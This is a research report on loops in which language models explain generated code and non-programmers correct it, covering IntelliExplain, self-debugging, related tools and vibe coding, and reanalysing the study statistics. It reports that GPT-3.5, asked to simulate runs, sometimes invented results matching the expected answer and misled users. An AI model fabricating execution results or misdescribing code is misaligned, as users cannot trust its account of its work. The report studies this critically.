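# Correcting AI-written code through explanations and user feedback: how the loop works for non-experts and why they may stop too early

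## The loop and the people who use it

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write computer code from a request in ordinary language. Since these chatbots reached the public in late 2022, people who never learned to program have used them to produce database queries, scripts and, lately, whole applications. These users still have to decide whether the code does what they meant, and they cannot tell by reading it. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, point out that code differs in this way from most other things people now generate. Someone with no training in art can look at a generated picture and know whether they like it, whereas a program can run without an error message and still compute the wrong thing.

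One response is to have the model explain its code in plain language. The user judges the explanation and says what is wrong, the model revises, and the cycle repeats. The best-documented version of this loop is IntelliExplain, which Yan, LaToza and Yao (2024) built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and tested with undergraduates.

In this report, a non-expert user is someone with little or no programming training who needs working code. Yan and colleagues include both novices who are just starting to program and "end-user programmers", who may have no formal training but write scripts or automate tasks for their own purposes. Of the 20 students who completed their two studies, 18 had no experience with databases and 19 had taken an introductory Python course, so most were new to one of the two languages in the study and beginners in the other.

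Nguyen and colleagues studied 120 students who had completed one introductory course and found that they struggled to write requests for code and to revise them when the code failed. The problems were at the level of that course, and automatic tests checked the code, so the students did not have to judge it themselves. They also had more training than many people who now have software written for them.

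SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into an SQL query. The model receives the question and the database's schema (its tables, their columns and the keys that link them), and must write a query whose result answers the question. The success rate is the share of tasks whose final code gives the expected results when run. Yan and colleagues counted an SQL query as successful if its results matched those of a reference query, and a Python function as successful if it passed every test case.

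An external check is evidence about correctness that does not come from the model's explanation. The simplest is a test with a known answer. For example, a function that rounds to the nearest multiple should return 20 when given 18 and 5. Someone has to know the right answer to write such a test, a difficulty software testers call the oracle problem. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) note in *FlowCheck* that automatic test generators easily run into it. If a generator takes its expected outputs from the existing code, its tests will pass even when that code is wrong.

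### The five steps

Yan and colleagues lay the loop out as follows.

1. The user asks a question in ordinary language and supplies the context that the task needs.
2. The model writes code.
3. The model explains that code in ordinary language.
4. The user judges the explanation and, on finding an error, describes it in their own words.
5. The model revises the code in response.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the user can find no more errors in the explanation and presses a button marked "Complete". Users could also give up on a question, and the experimenters asked them to skip any they had not solved within five minutes.

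The loop ends when the user recognises that the code is correct, but it also ends when the code is wrong and its explanation doesn't make the user suspicious.

Users had to rely on the explanation more for SQL than for Python. In the Python tasks, the context included test cases with their expected outputs, and the interface showed what the code actually returned. Users could compare the two and use the explanation, a short description of the program's logic, to work out why a test had failed. In the SQL tasks, the context was the database schema with three sample records from each table. Users saw the query's result but had no expected result to compare it with, so their judgement in step 4 depended mainly on the explanation.

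### One round, worked through

In step 1, the user asks a question about a database of tennis matches, such as this one from the study's materials: "How many different winners both participated in the WTA Championships and were left handed?" In step 2, the model writes a query that counts the distinct values of `winner_id` in the `matches` table where the tournament is the WTA Championships and the winner's hand is `'L'`. The query also requires the loser's hand to be something other than `'L'`, which was not part of the question.

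Someone who knows SQL would quickly spot `loser_hand != 'L'`. For everyone else, step 3 of IntelliExplain has the model translate the query back into a question. Yan and colleagues' prompt includes the user's original question, an instruction to follow its style, and 13 hand-written examples, because people spot a mismatch more easily between two similarly worded questions. The restated question is about the number of unique left-handed winners who took part in the WTA Championships, with the added condition "but their opponents were not left-handed".

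In step 4 the user compares the two questions and finds that the end of the restated one has no counterpart in the original. Yan and colleagues describe the error as an additional condition that the original question does not mention. The user's comment can be short, such as "It doesn't matter which hand the opponent plays with." In step 5 the model receives the first query, its explanation and the user's comment, along with four worked examples of corrections. The correct revision removes only the condition on the loser. A new explanation of the revised query should then match the original question, and the user can stop.

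The query's result would have helped the user little in spotting the error. It is a single number, and the user doesn't know the correct one. The faulty query may even return the correct number. If the table records a hand for every loser, the faulty query leaves out a left-handed player only when everyone she beat at the tournament was also left-handed. If there is no such player, both queries return the same number, and a success rate that compares results would count the faulty query as correct. The restated question shows the extra condition regardless of the data.

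### Open chat and self-debugging

Most people who get code from a chatbot use no such structure. Before building IntelliExplain, Yan and colleagues watched ten participants attempt the same tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo in an ordinary chat window, where the model explained its code only when asked and in no set format. In more than 85% of cases, participants asked for a line-by-line explanation of all the code. The explanations were often too long to hold their attention, or full of terms they did not know, such as JOIN and GROUP BY. In roughly a third of conversations, participants asked the model to simulate running the code, and it sometimes made up a final result that matched the expected one.

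The loop replaces each of these improvisations with a fixed step. The system gives an explanation in a set format every round, runs the code in a real interpreter, and prompts the user for feedback on the explanation. People who used the loop solved more tasks than people who used plain chat, but they still failed most of the SQL tasks.

A model can also run the loop without a person. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models generate code, run it, explain it, and then judge whether it was correct. The process ends when the feedback indicates that the code is correct or when it reaches a maximum number of turns. The feedback can come from tests, if there are any, or from the model alone.

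In one of their examples, the task is to find customers who have both "On Road" and "Shipped" orders. The first query joins the two conditions with OR, so it would return customers with either kind of order. The model explains the query, finds that the explanation doesn't match the question, and replaces OR with AND. The new query returns an empty table because a single order cannot have two statuses. On the third attempt, the model finds the customers for each status separately and keeps those who appear in both lists. The model made these corrections without human feedback, with help from the empty table.

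The gains depended on whether the model had tests to check its code against. On Spider, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark without tests, self-debugging with explanations improved accuracy by 2–3%; where tests were available, Chen and colleagues report gains of up to 12%. Later work, such as *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025), has the model write the tests as well. The code is run on these tests, but the model also supplies the expected answers, so any misreading of the request carries over into the tests.

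The main reason to keep a person in the loop is that the user can compare the model's explanation with what they meant. A model that debugs itself can compare its explanation only with the words of the question, and when those words are ambiguous, only the user knows which reading is right.

### Where the loop came from

Text-to-SQL systems involved users before chatbots existed, but the early ones asked very little of them. *DialSQL* (Gur, Yavuz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a system that picks out a suspect part of a query and offers alternatives. Given a question about countries that joined NATO before 2004, it starts from a query that counts countries with a joining date equal to 2004. It asks whether the user wants a total number and, when the user says no, offers options that include "all the results". It then handles the date the same way. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 69.0% with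 an average of 2.4 questions per query, but the "user" was a program with access to the correct answer.

*Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2019) simplified the exchange to yes-or-no questions. Its system, MISP, asks about a component of the query only when the underlying model is uncertain about it, for instance when the model gives its choice a probability below 0.95. The gains were smaller with real users than with simulated ones. With the strongest underlying model, a simulated user raised the share of queries with correct results from 89% to 95% on a sample of 100 questions, but with real users the share was 88%.

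The evaluators were judging questions other people had written, taken from a public dataset, and often could not tell what the questions meant. When Yao and colleagues showed them the table contents and the correct query beforehand, the figure rose to 93.7%. The IntelliExplain participants also worked on questions from public datasets. People who ask their own questions at least know what they want, so some of the participants' mistakes may come from working on other people's questions more than from the loop.

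In both systems the user only answers questions that the system selects, so an error it doesn't flag never comes up. *Speak to your Parser* (Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah, 2020) instead let users identify the error. It showed them a plain-language explanation of a wrong query and collected their corrections as free text. The best model tested could act on 25.1% of the corrections, compared with an estimated 81.5% for humans. *NL-EDIT* (Elgohary, Meek and colleagues, 2021) reached 41.17% by training a model to translate each correction into a list of edits, such as removing a condition or adding a column.

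Free-text feedback lets users describe any problem, but they must find the error themselves, and the system must then interpret their comment. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, observe that interpreting such a comment can be as hard as interpreting the original request. In their own system, users edit the explanation instead. IntelliExplain kept free text and used a general-purpose language model to interpret it. This removed the need to train a separate correction model for each programming language, so the same loop could also be used for Python.

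### From one query to whole applications

The code in these studies was small, either a single query or a Python function for an entry-level exercise. By 2026 non-experts were asking for much larger programs. *Software as Content* (2026) describes commercial tools such as Lovable, Bolt and v0 that generate a full application from one prompt, including a database and log-in. This practice is usually called vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in early 2025. It means building software by instructing a model and judging the running result, without reading the code.

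*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows a professor of primary school studies who made an application for managing school trips. She prepared a specification, tested the output and had the bugs corrected. The tool made significant mistakes during this process. Clinicians with little or no coding experience have also built digital health apps, though *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) notes "important caveats".

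Vibe coding keeps four of the five steps (the request, the code, the feedback and the revision) but makes the explanation in step 3 optional. Users judge the application mainly by clicking through it. Vir and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to determining whether the application behaves as intended. What users see on the screen can mislead them, as a bad explanation can. In one of the paper's examples, a shop page shows "Discount applied!" while the total stays the same.

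*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software this way: 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals. The three groups had broadly similar views of the strengths and weaknesses of AI-generated code, but less experienced respondents relied more on prompting again than on debugging by hand. Non-developers were the only group to report never checking the code before use, whereas about 45% of professionals said they always did. The non-developers were aware of the risks but lacked the means to act on them. These habits are self-reported, and the professionals may overstate how often they check.

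As in the original loop, the user of a vibe-coded application stops when they see nothing wrong. In the tennis example, one sentence contained everything the user had to inspect. The user of a school-trips application would have to look at every screen, every stored record, and what happens when someone does things in an unexpected order.

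## Whether the loop raises success: the main experiment

Most of the evidence that an explanation loop helps non-experts get working code comes from one comparison. Yan and colleagues gave ten students plain GPT-3.5 chat and another ten the IntelliExplain loop. Both groups were given the same ten SQL tasks and ten Python tasks, and the students with the loop had about twice the success rate. But the groups were small, and the explanations they read were not the only difference between them.

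### The tasks

The SQL questions came from Spider and the Python exercises from MBPP, a collection of entry-level programming problems. Yan and colleagues wanted to watch people correct errors, so they kept only questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong on its first attempt. Anyone who accepted that first answer would fail the task.

They sorted the tasks by how much repair the first answer needed. An SQL task was easy if one or two edits would fix the query, medium if it took three to five, and hard if it took more. A Python task was easy if one or two lines had to change, medium if three to five did, and hard if the code needed a complete rewrite. For the easy question "What is the grade of each high schooler?", the model's query returned each student's ID number as well as the grade, so the fix was to drop the ID column. For the hard question "What is the area code in which the most voters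 voted?", the model's query returned a state.

These levels measure the work of fixing an error by editing code, so a person who gives feedback in words may find a "hard" error easy. Yan and colleagues' opening example is the question about voters. In the loop, the user reads the restated question "In what state did the highest number of voters cast their votes?" and replies "Return an area code, not the state." The next restatement is about area codes, and the user accepts it. In the plain-chat version, the user sees the query, asks what its JOIN operation does and how the tables are combined, and continues for nine more turns. This example shows the loop at its best, and most of the SQL attempts in the experiment went less well.

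### The results

| Success rate | Plain chat | Loop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 10.33% | 21.86% | 11.53 points |
| Python | 26.44% | 51.75% | 25.31 points |

That is roughly one in ten SQL tasks solved with chat and two in ten with the loop. The gain in Python was more than twice as large in percentage points, but the two gains are about the same relative to the starting rates. Participants with the loop also took less time. Yan and colleagues reported time savings of 39.0% for SQL and 15.6% for Python in the abstract of their first version.

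Success on Python tasks of medium difficulty did not improve, so the whole Python gain came from the easy and hard tasks. That pattern is odd if the loop helps in general, but it may mean little because the ten tasks are spread over three levels. With only a few tasks at each level, one awkward exercise could cancel the gain for its level. The SQL breakdown is even harder to interpret because the published counts of tasks by level add up to nine instead of ten.

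The paper also gives two figures for the Python gain, 29.89 points in the text and 25.31 in the table. The table's figure is the one to use because it matches the difference between the two published rates.

Yan and colleagues left skipped tasks out of the results. Out of 100 tasks per language, the chat group skipped 10 in SQL and 8 in Python, and the loop group skipped 6 in SQL and 15 in Python. If skips count as failures, as they would for someone who needs the code, Python success is about 24% with chat and 44% with the loop, and the gain shrinks from 25 points to roughly 20. The SQL gain stays at about 11 points. This rough recalculation treats each published rate as a share of the tasks the group did not skip. Skipping is still less harmful than accepting wrong code, because people who skip know they don't have working code.

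### How firm the numbers are

With ten people in each group, a few unusually able participants can produce a large difference by chance, so Yan and colleagues used t tests. A t test gives a p value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two conditions were equally good. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

The published t and p values fit one-sided tests with 9 degrees of freedom. A one-sided test counts only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the p value here. That choice is hard to defend for a new interface, since the loop could also have confused people or slowed them down. The 9 degrees of freedom are also puzzling, because they would suit ten matched pairs, but the two groups consisted of different people. An ordinary test on two separate groups of ten has 18.

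The table below gives the p values under each choice. The two-sided values were recalculated from the published results and do not appear in the paper.

| Outcome | One-sided, 9 degrees of freedom (fits the paper) | Two-sided, 9 degrees | Two-sided, 18 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL success | 0.042 | 0.084 | about 0.07 |
| Python success | 0.021 | 0.042 | about 0.03 |
| SQL time | 0.014 | 0.028 | about 0.02 |
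| Python time | 0.047 | 0.094 | about 0.08 |

On two-sided tests, the gain in Python success and the reduction in SQL time remain significant, but the gain in SQL success and the reduction in Python time do not. A stricter analysis would also correct for running four tests, which makes a false positive more likely. A standard correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.0125, and none of the four results meets it, even on one-sided tests.

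The loop may still have made a difference. All four results point the same way, and a doubling of the success rate would matter a great deal if it held up, but twenty people are too few to establish it. The tests also account only for variation between people, so they indicate what might happen if ten other students used the loop on these same tasks but provide little evidence about other tasks.

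### What else differed between the groups

The most serious difference is that only the loop group saw the results of running the code. The Python tasks came with test cases, so the results gave that group an external check. An ordinary chat window with a "Run" button might have produced much of the Python gain.

This problem affects the SQL comparison less, because there was no expected result to check against. A gain there is more likely to come from the explanations and the fixed rounds of feedback. However, the statistical evidence for the SQL gain is weaker.

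The two studies also ran one after the other. Yan and colleagues designed the loop after watching the chat group struggle with the same tasks, so they could not assign people at random to chat or loop. The loop group may have been better at this kind of work. Because the loop was designed around difficulties observed on those twenty tasks, it may also suit them better than it suits others. A trial on new tasks would have tested this.

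Finally, IntelliExplain changed several things at once. Yan and colleagues name the explanations and the structure of the interaction as the two elements that matter, but they did not test either one alone. The restated question may account for most of the effect, or people may give better feedback whenever a system asks for it, whatever the explanation looks like.

### A study that found no gain

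An earlier experiment with more participants and a stronger design found no significant benefit from tools that help people find and fix errors in SQL. Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair*, recruited 26 people: nine novices, ten with some knowledge of SQL and seven experienced users. Each worked for 45 minutes on queries that text-to-SQL models had got wrong, and completed 22 on average. A web application picked each query at random and assigned it to one of four conditions, so everyone used all four.

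In the baseline condition, participants looked at the query's result and edited the SQL by hand. The second used a version of DIY, a tool that breaks a long query into shorter ones, explains each in words and shows its intermediate result. Users could correct a wrong table or column name from a drop-down menu. The third used SQLVis, which draws the query as a graph. The fourth used MISP, Yao and colleagues' dialogue system.

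Accuracy was 55% with hand editing, 56% with DIY, 60% with SQLVis and 53% with MISP, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.82). Completion times did not differ significantly either, with averages ranging from 109.7 seconds for hand editing to 128.5 seconds for MISP. On hard queries, DIY and SQLVis each reached 36% accuracy against 21% for hand editing, but there were too few hard queries to rule out chance.

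These results only partly test the loop, because no condition combined an explanation with free-text feedback that a modern language model interprets. MISP let users converse but did not explain the changes it made. DIY explained the query but allowed repairs only through the menu, which could swap one name for another but not add or remove a clause. Most participants found DIY effective for identifying the wrong part of a query, but half thought it was no use for repairing it. An explanation that helps people find an error will not raise success if they cannot then repair it, and IntelliExplain was designed to make repair easier.

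The analysis may also have hidden a benefit of the tools. When participants ignored the tool and edited the query by hand, Ning and colleagues counted the task under the baseline. Experienced users often did this, using DIY on 53% of the queries where it was available and SQLVis on 43%, compared with 86% and 88% for novices. The baseline therefore included extra queries from the people best able to fix SQL themselves, which probably raised its accuracy.

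The study was also small, with 26 participants. With about 143 queries in each condition, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions is roughly 12 percentage points either way. DIY's observed advantage over hand editing was one point, but the data are still just about compatible with a true advantage as large as IntelliExplain's 11.5 points in SQL. The study gives good reason to doubt that explanations help by themselves, but it can't rule out that a complete loop helps.

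The underlying models were also older than GPT-3.5. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024) later added a GPT-4-based system to the error analysis. It made fewer mistakes than the older models, but the proportions of each type were similar. The paper did not include a new user study on the GPT-4-based system's errors.

That GPT-4 system answered 86.7% of the test questions correctly, excluding the hardest level. Both user studies included only wrong answers, so their results don't directly show how much a loop would help in everyday use. If a loop raised success by 11.5 points on the remaining 13.3% of questions, and users never spoiled a correct query, overall success would rise by about 1.5 points. The benefit would be larger for requests that models get wrong more often, and smaller if users broke correct code, which neither experiment could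 measure.

### Later comparisons

Yan and colleagues tested only once whether their result would carry over to a stronger model, in a GPT-4 pilot with a single participant. One person's score can't separate the effect of the model from that person's ability, so the pilot doesn't show whether the result carries over.

Several later systems have let people read and correct a model's explanation of its work, with some favourable results. *SQLucid* (2024) combines explanations that users can edit with intermediate query results and visual links between the two. In a study of 30 participants, it helped people query data faster and more accurately. This counts against the null result of Ning and colleagues, and suggests that explanations help more when users can act on them directly. But SQLucid also combines several features, and showing intermediate results is itself helpful, so the improvement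 may not come from the editable explanations alone.

Of the later studies, *Dango* (2025) best separates the effects of the loop's parts. It tests a tool for cleaning up data tables that uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The 38 participants ranged from those with no programming experience to those with five or more years, and about a third had taken at most one introductory course. Each participant completed three tasks, each under a different condition. In all three conditions, they could chat with the system or demonstrate a change on the table itself.

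- With the first version, the model summarised its script in ordinary language, and users replied in the chat.
- The second version replaced the summary with a step-by-step explanation that users could edit. Fixed rules generated it from the script, so that it could not misdescribe the code.
- The third version added multiple-choice questions about anything unclear in the request, such as how many missing values should count as too many.

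Nearly everyone produced a correct script within ten minutes. Two participants failed with the first version, and nobody failed with the other two. Participants took an average of 3 minutes 30 seconds with the third version, 45% less than with the first and 32% less than with the second. Those percentages imply that the editable explanation saved a little over a minute and the questions saved more than a minute and a half. The paper counts wrong scripts and irrelevant questions together. Their rate was 0.65 with the first version's summary, 0.59 with the second's step-by-step explanation and 0.18 when the third added questions.

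In this study, the better explanation helped, but asking the user what they meant before writing the code helped more. IntelliExplain has no such step, so its users can correct a misreading only after the model has turned it into code and they have noticed it in the explanation.

Participants in *Dango* had a near-perfect success rate, but they could try again after submitting a wrong script to the experimenter. They averaged between 1.43 and 2 attempts per task, depending on the version. Someone working alone has no experimenter to tell them that the script is wrong. The study shows that people can reach correct code quickly with these tools, but it does not measure how often they would have stopped too early without that help.

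Another approach is to show users the model's plan before it writes any code. In *NeuroSync* (2025), the system draws its interpretation of a request as a graph of subtasks. In one scenario, a user who wants to save an article from a website deletes a step for checking content safety, which she had not asked for, and adds one for extracting the headings. The model writes code only after she confirms the graph. The controlled study involved 12 postgraduates with limited programming experience, from fields such as art, linguistics and architecture. They were the kind of non-experts this report covers, but the sample was barely larger than one of the IntelliExplain groups.

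*NaturalEdit* (2025) has a better control condition than most. Participants used both the full system and a version without its three main features that still gave a fixed summary of the code, so the comparison measures what those features add beyond an ordinary explanation. However, all 20 participants used AI programming tools frequently or almost always. They may get more out of a detailed explanation than someone who cannot read code, or need it less.

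By 2026 the comparison had shifted to coding agents, which modify code themselves on request. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) gave participants a web development task and assigned them either an agent or a chatbot that left the writing to them. Participants then answered questions about their own code and extended it without the agent's help. Those who had used the agent did better on the extension, but they did worse once the analysis accounted for the code's initial accuracy. They had started the extension with more accurate code but understood it less well. The study did not test an explanation loop, but its results are a reason to measure non-experts' understanding separately from their success in such a loop.

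No study published by October 2026 appears to have repeated the IntelliExplain experiment with a current model. A repetition would also need a different baseline, because the plain chat in the original experiment did not run the code, whereas the application builders of 2026 show users a working program from the first prompt. If much of the original gain came from seeing the output, users of these tools already have that benefit, and any further gain from a loop would have to come from the explanation and the feedback.

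## What an explanation of code shows and what it hides

A user who cannot read code can correct only the errors that show up in the explanation. Yan and colleagues called an explanation precise if it correctly describes what the code does, and discriminative if a reader could tell from it that the code is wrong. Nearly all of IntelliExplain's explanations were precise, but about half of those for wrong SQL queries were not discriminative. Whether an explanation reveals an error depends largely on how the system turns code into text.

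### Four ways to turn code into text

Participants in the plain-chat study mostly asked for a line-by-line explanation, in which the model takes the code in order and puts each line into words. One of the study's example queries answers the question "What is the most frequent status of bookings?":

`SELECT status_code FROM bookings GROUP BY status_code ORDER BY count(*) DESC LIMIT 1`

A line-by-line explanation of this query covers every step: it takes the status codes from the bookings table, groups the bookings that share a code, sorts the groups from largest to smallest, and keeps only the first. An attentive reader could in principle find any error in the query this way. But users must first work out which question those steps would answer before they can compare it with the one they had in mind. Technical terms made this harder. Participants asked for jargon to be clarified in 37.5%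 of SQL conversations and 22.2% of Python conversations, often after receiving a complete explanation.

For SQL, IntelliExplain restates the query as a question. The bookings query becomes "Which status code appears most often in bookings?", which the user can compare with their original question. Yan and colleagues chose this form because many of GPT-3.5's SQL errors, such as returning a state when the user wanted an area code, came from misunderstanding a concept in the question.

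The restated question leaves out the procedure, however. If two statuses tie for first place, the query returns only one of them, and a user can't tell this from the restated question. The restatement can also omit extra output. The faulty query about high schoolers returned their ID numbers along with their grades, but a model could reasonably restate it as a question only about grades.

A longer program can get every concept right and still contain a logic error. For Python, IntelliExplain therefore has the model write a concise description of what the program does and then how it does it. The prompt includes eight handwritten examples. In one task, the user wanted the kth element of an array, but the model's function sorted the array first. The description mentions the sorting and the "kth smallest element", neither of which was in the request. For the first element of the array 9, 4,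 6, the function would return 4 instead of 9.

Most Python users looked at the test results first and turned to the description when a test failed. Yan and colleagues found that as the code became more complex, the descriptions sometimes missed details of its logic and the errors in those details.

In all these forms a language model writes the explanation and may misdescribe the code. Tian and colleagues used fixed rules instead. Their system, STEPS, splits an SQL query into clauses, translates each SQL term into a set phrase, and puts the clauses in the order in which the database executes them. SELECT becomes "Return", WHERE becomes "Keep the records where", and LIMIT 1 becomes "return the first record". Applied to the bookings query, the rules would give roughly these steps:

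1. In table bookings.
2. Group the records based on the status code.
3. Sort the records based on the number of records in descending order, and return the first record.
4. Return the status code.

An explanation generated by rules cannot contain a made-up condition, and "return the first record" can at least lead the reader to wonder about ties. But the reader must again compare a question with a list of operations, and step 3 makes sense only to someone who realises that it sorts groups. STEPS also uses the database's table and column names as they are, however obscure, unless someone supplies more readable ones in advance.

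Tian and colleagues tested STEPS with 24 people, ten of whom had never used SQL. In ten minutes, they completed an average of 5.7 out of eight tasks correctly, compared with 3.5 using DIY and 1.7 using MISP, the two earlier tools that Ning and colleagues had also tested. Twenty-two wrote that they valued the step-by-step explanations. But STEPS also let them edit any step, which neither of the other tools allowed, so the result doesn't measure the effect of the explanations alone. About one in seven of the tasks they completed with STEPS was still wrong.

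More recent systems try to connect the explanation to the user's words. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, describes annotations that link each clause of a query to the phrase it came from, such as `WHERE year = 2023` to "in 2023". In the tennis example, the condition on the loser's hand would have no phrase to link to, unless the model invented a connection. A missing condition would be harder to spot, because there would be no clause to annotate. The survey also describes justifications the model gives while building the query. Its example mentions a sales table "filtered by region", which would still be true if the query used the wrong region.

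### When right and wrong code get the same description

If a system gives the same description to a correct program and a faulty one, a reader who sees only the description cannot tell the programs apart. Reading more carefully or knowing how to program doesn't help.

*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this with GPT-4. The original function returns the first element of a heap, a data structure that here keeps its smallest element at the front. The researchers changed the function to return the last element, but GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest element, which is false for the changed version. If GPT-4 had described both as returning "an element of the heap", both descriptions would have been true, but the reader still could not have told which function was wrong.

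Most descriptions give the reader some useful information, but they may require close reading. Yan and colleagues' Python prompt includes the function `is_not_prime`. The function starts with the answer False, checks every whole number from 2 up to the square root of its input, and changes the answer to True if any divides the input evenly.

The accompanying description gives the same procedure in plain language. It also states that the answer is True when the program finds a divisor and False otherwise, and what each answer means.

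The first difficulty is that True means "not prime". Someone who skims the description and expects True for a prime number would report an error that isn't there. The second is a real error, which appears only when the reader tries particular numbers:

| Number | Divisors tried | Returned | Meaning | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2, 3 | True | Not prime | Yes |
| 7 | 2 | False | Prime | Yes |
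| 2 | None | False | Prime | Yes |
| 1 | None | False | Prime | No |

The number 1 is not prime, but its square root is 1, so the function has no numbers from 2 upwards to try. It finds no divisor and wrongly returns False, as it also does for 0. The description gives the procedure correctly, but to work out the error from it, a reader would have to think of trying 1, see that "otherwise" covers the case where there is nothing to check, and know that 1 is not prime.

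A corrected function would treat numbers below 2 separately. Its description might mention that special case in an extra sentence, but the user of the faulty function would see only the description without it. That user has to notice that something is missing, whereas in the tennis example the query had an extra condition, which appeared in the explanation as extra words. If the description of the corrected function left out the special case for brevity, it would be identical to the description of the faulty one.

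### How often explanations reveal the error

Yan and colleagues checked the first explanation for each of their 20 tasks, all of which started with wrong code. All 20 explanations were precise, but only five of the ten for SQL and seven of the ten for Python were discriminative.

They then repeated the check on a larger sample. GPT-3.5 wrote code for 1,034 SQL questions, getting 214 wrong, and 500 Python exercises, getting 140 wrong. The researchers had it explain the wrong answers and inspected 30 explanations for each language. All were precise except one SQL explanation, which did not match its query. Of the precise explanations, 15 of 29 for SQL (51.7%) and 20 of 30 for Python (66.7%) revealed the error.

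With samples this small, each figure has a margin of error of about 16 or 17 percentage points either way, so the difference between the languages may be due to chance. If the difference is real, one explanation, which Yan and colleagues favour, is that the restated questions are short. The prompts may also have contributed. The SQL prompt says to imitate the user's question, which could make the restatement reflect what the user asked rather than what the query does, whereas the Python prompt doesn't include the user's request. Nobody has tested the two explanations separately.

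The figures also measure only what a reader could find in an explanation. The researchers already knew that each program was wrong when they inspected its explanation. Users get no such warning with SQL, and the figures don't show whether they would notice an error that the explanation reveals.

A more detailed explanation can show more of what the code does. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that turns Python into structured English, mostly by fixed rules. Conditions, loops and formulas keep their exact content. Where the rules would produce unreadable text, as with many calls to code libraries, a language model writes a short phrase describing the action.

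They collected about 200 bugs each from Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on a set of difficult Python tasks. Two experienced programmers judged that the bug was recognisable from the English text in 169 of 203 cases for Claude (83%) and 156 of 191 for DeepSeek (82%). These shares are higher than the two thirds that Yan and colleagues found for Python, but the tasks and models were different, and the programmers could also see the code, the tests and the error messages.

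Most of the remaining bugs depended on details of Python itself, such as which library function to call, what its arguments mean or what side effects it has. An explanation that stays close to the code can name the right function and arguments, but a non-expert will still not know whether that function does what they need.

Between 44% and 47% of the visible bugs came from requests that didn't fully specify what the user wanted. For example, the model might drop records that the user expected to keep, or return a substitute value when the user wanted an error message. Explanations suit these cases well because they show which choice the model made, and the user knows whether it was the right one.

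### Whether newer models describe the code accurately

Early models often explained code incorrectly. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) cites one of the first evaluations, in which 67.2% of explanations by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, were correct. Readers also need explanations to be complete. In *SQL-Commenter* (2026), SQL experts rated comments on queries separately for correctness and for completeness, which meant covering all the important elements, such as joins, filters and aggregations.

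Khatib and colleagues come closest to measuring whether recent models' explanations are discriminative. They asked a model to explain a program in plain English, made a small change that altered the program's behaviour, and asked again in a new session. A person then compared the two explanations, and the model passed if the person could identify the change from them.

Researchers made 150 changes to 50 short human-written programs. GPT-4's explanations showed the change 49.3% of the time and GPT-5.2's showed it 85.3% of the time, still missing about one change in seven. GPT-5.2 did best when the researchers changed a value (92%) and worst when they removed, repeated or moved a statement (76%).

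GPT-4 failed in two ways. Some explanations were too general to mention the part that had changed, so they fitted both versions. Others described what the code was evidently supposed to do instead of what it did. In one program, the researchers replaced the customers' wallet balances with the contents of their shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet:". GPT-4 still described the program as printing wallet balances. Names and labels in the code seem to have led it to describe what a program of that kind usually does.

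Longer programs were much harder. In a separate test on 12 programs written mostly by GPT-4, the model passed 76.5% of the time on single functions but only 17.3% on programs that run several threads at once. The researchers did not test GPT-5.2 on these programs, so its 85.3% applies only to short code. An application with dozens of functions would probably score lower, but nobody has measured by how much.

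The test is also easier than a user's task in one respect, because the person comparing the explanations had both versions side by side and knew what kind of change to look for. A user sees only one explanation of one program.

In over 48% of the cases it passed, GPT-5.2 went beyond describing the change and used words such as "bug" or "incorrect". This comes close to what *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) calls fault-awareness, where the model's account describes the actual defect. For a non-expert, such a warning is far more useful than an accurate description of a loop. However, these cases were mostly departures from well-known algorithms. If a model misreads a request and writes ordinary code for the wrong task, the code contains no such departure for it to flag.

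In *FaithfulPersona*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) measure the faithfulness of explanations without a human judge. They have a language model write a new program from an explanation, without seeing the original code, and then test the new program. If it passes, the explanation contained enough information to reproduce what the code does. This works for their 169 solutions to programming-contest problems, but the test results would need to be interpreted the opposite way for faulty code. A faithful explanation of a wrong program should lead to another wrong program. If the new program passes every test, the explanation probably describes what the user wanted and hides the error.

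### Invented results

A vague explanation leaves out an error, but a false one can persuade the user that the code works. This happened in the plain-chat study when participants asked GPT-3.5 to work through the code on an example, with requests such as "Show me you doing number 35."

The model in that study could not run the code, so it wrote out what a run might look like. The steps did not always follow the code, and the arithmetic could be wrong even when the steps looked right. Sometimes the final result was simply the expected answer. Yan and colleagues report that participants who relied on these simulations were often misled and failed the task.

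They use this to explain why participants using plain chat solved 46.3% of the medium Python tasks but only 28.9% of the easy ones. For simple code, the simulation often gave little more than the made-up result. For longer code, it included intermediate steps, which participants could check to find the error even if the final answer was false. Participants also made more mistakes in their own mental arithmetic on the easy tasks. With so few tasks at each level, the difference may be due to chance, but the account is plausible.

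IntelliExplain avoided the problem of false explanations by running the code and showing its real output. The risk remains wherever the user has only the model's explanation, and programming experience may offer little protection. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), low-quality explanations made programmers' judgements less accurate and more confident.

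### Length against coverage

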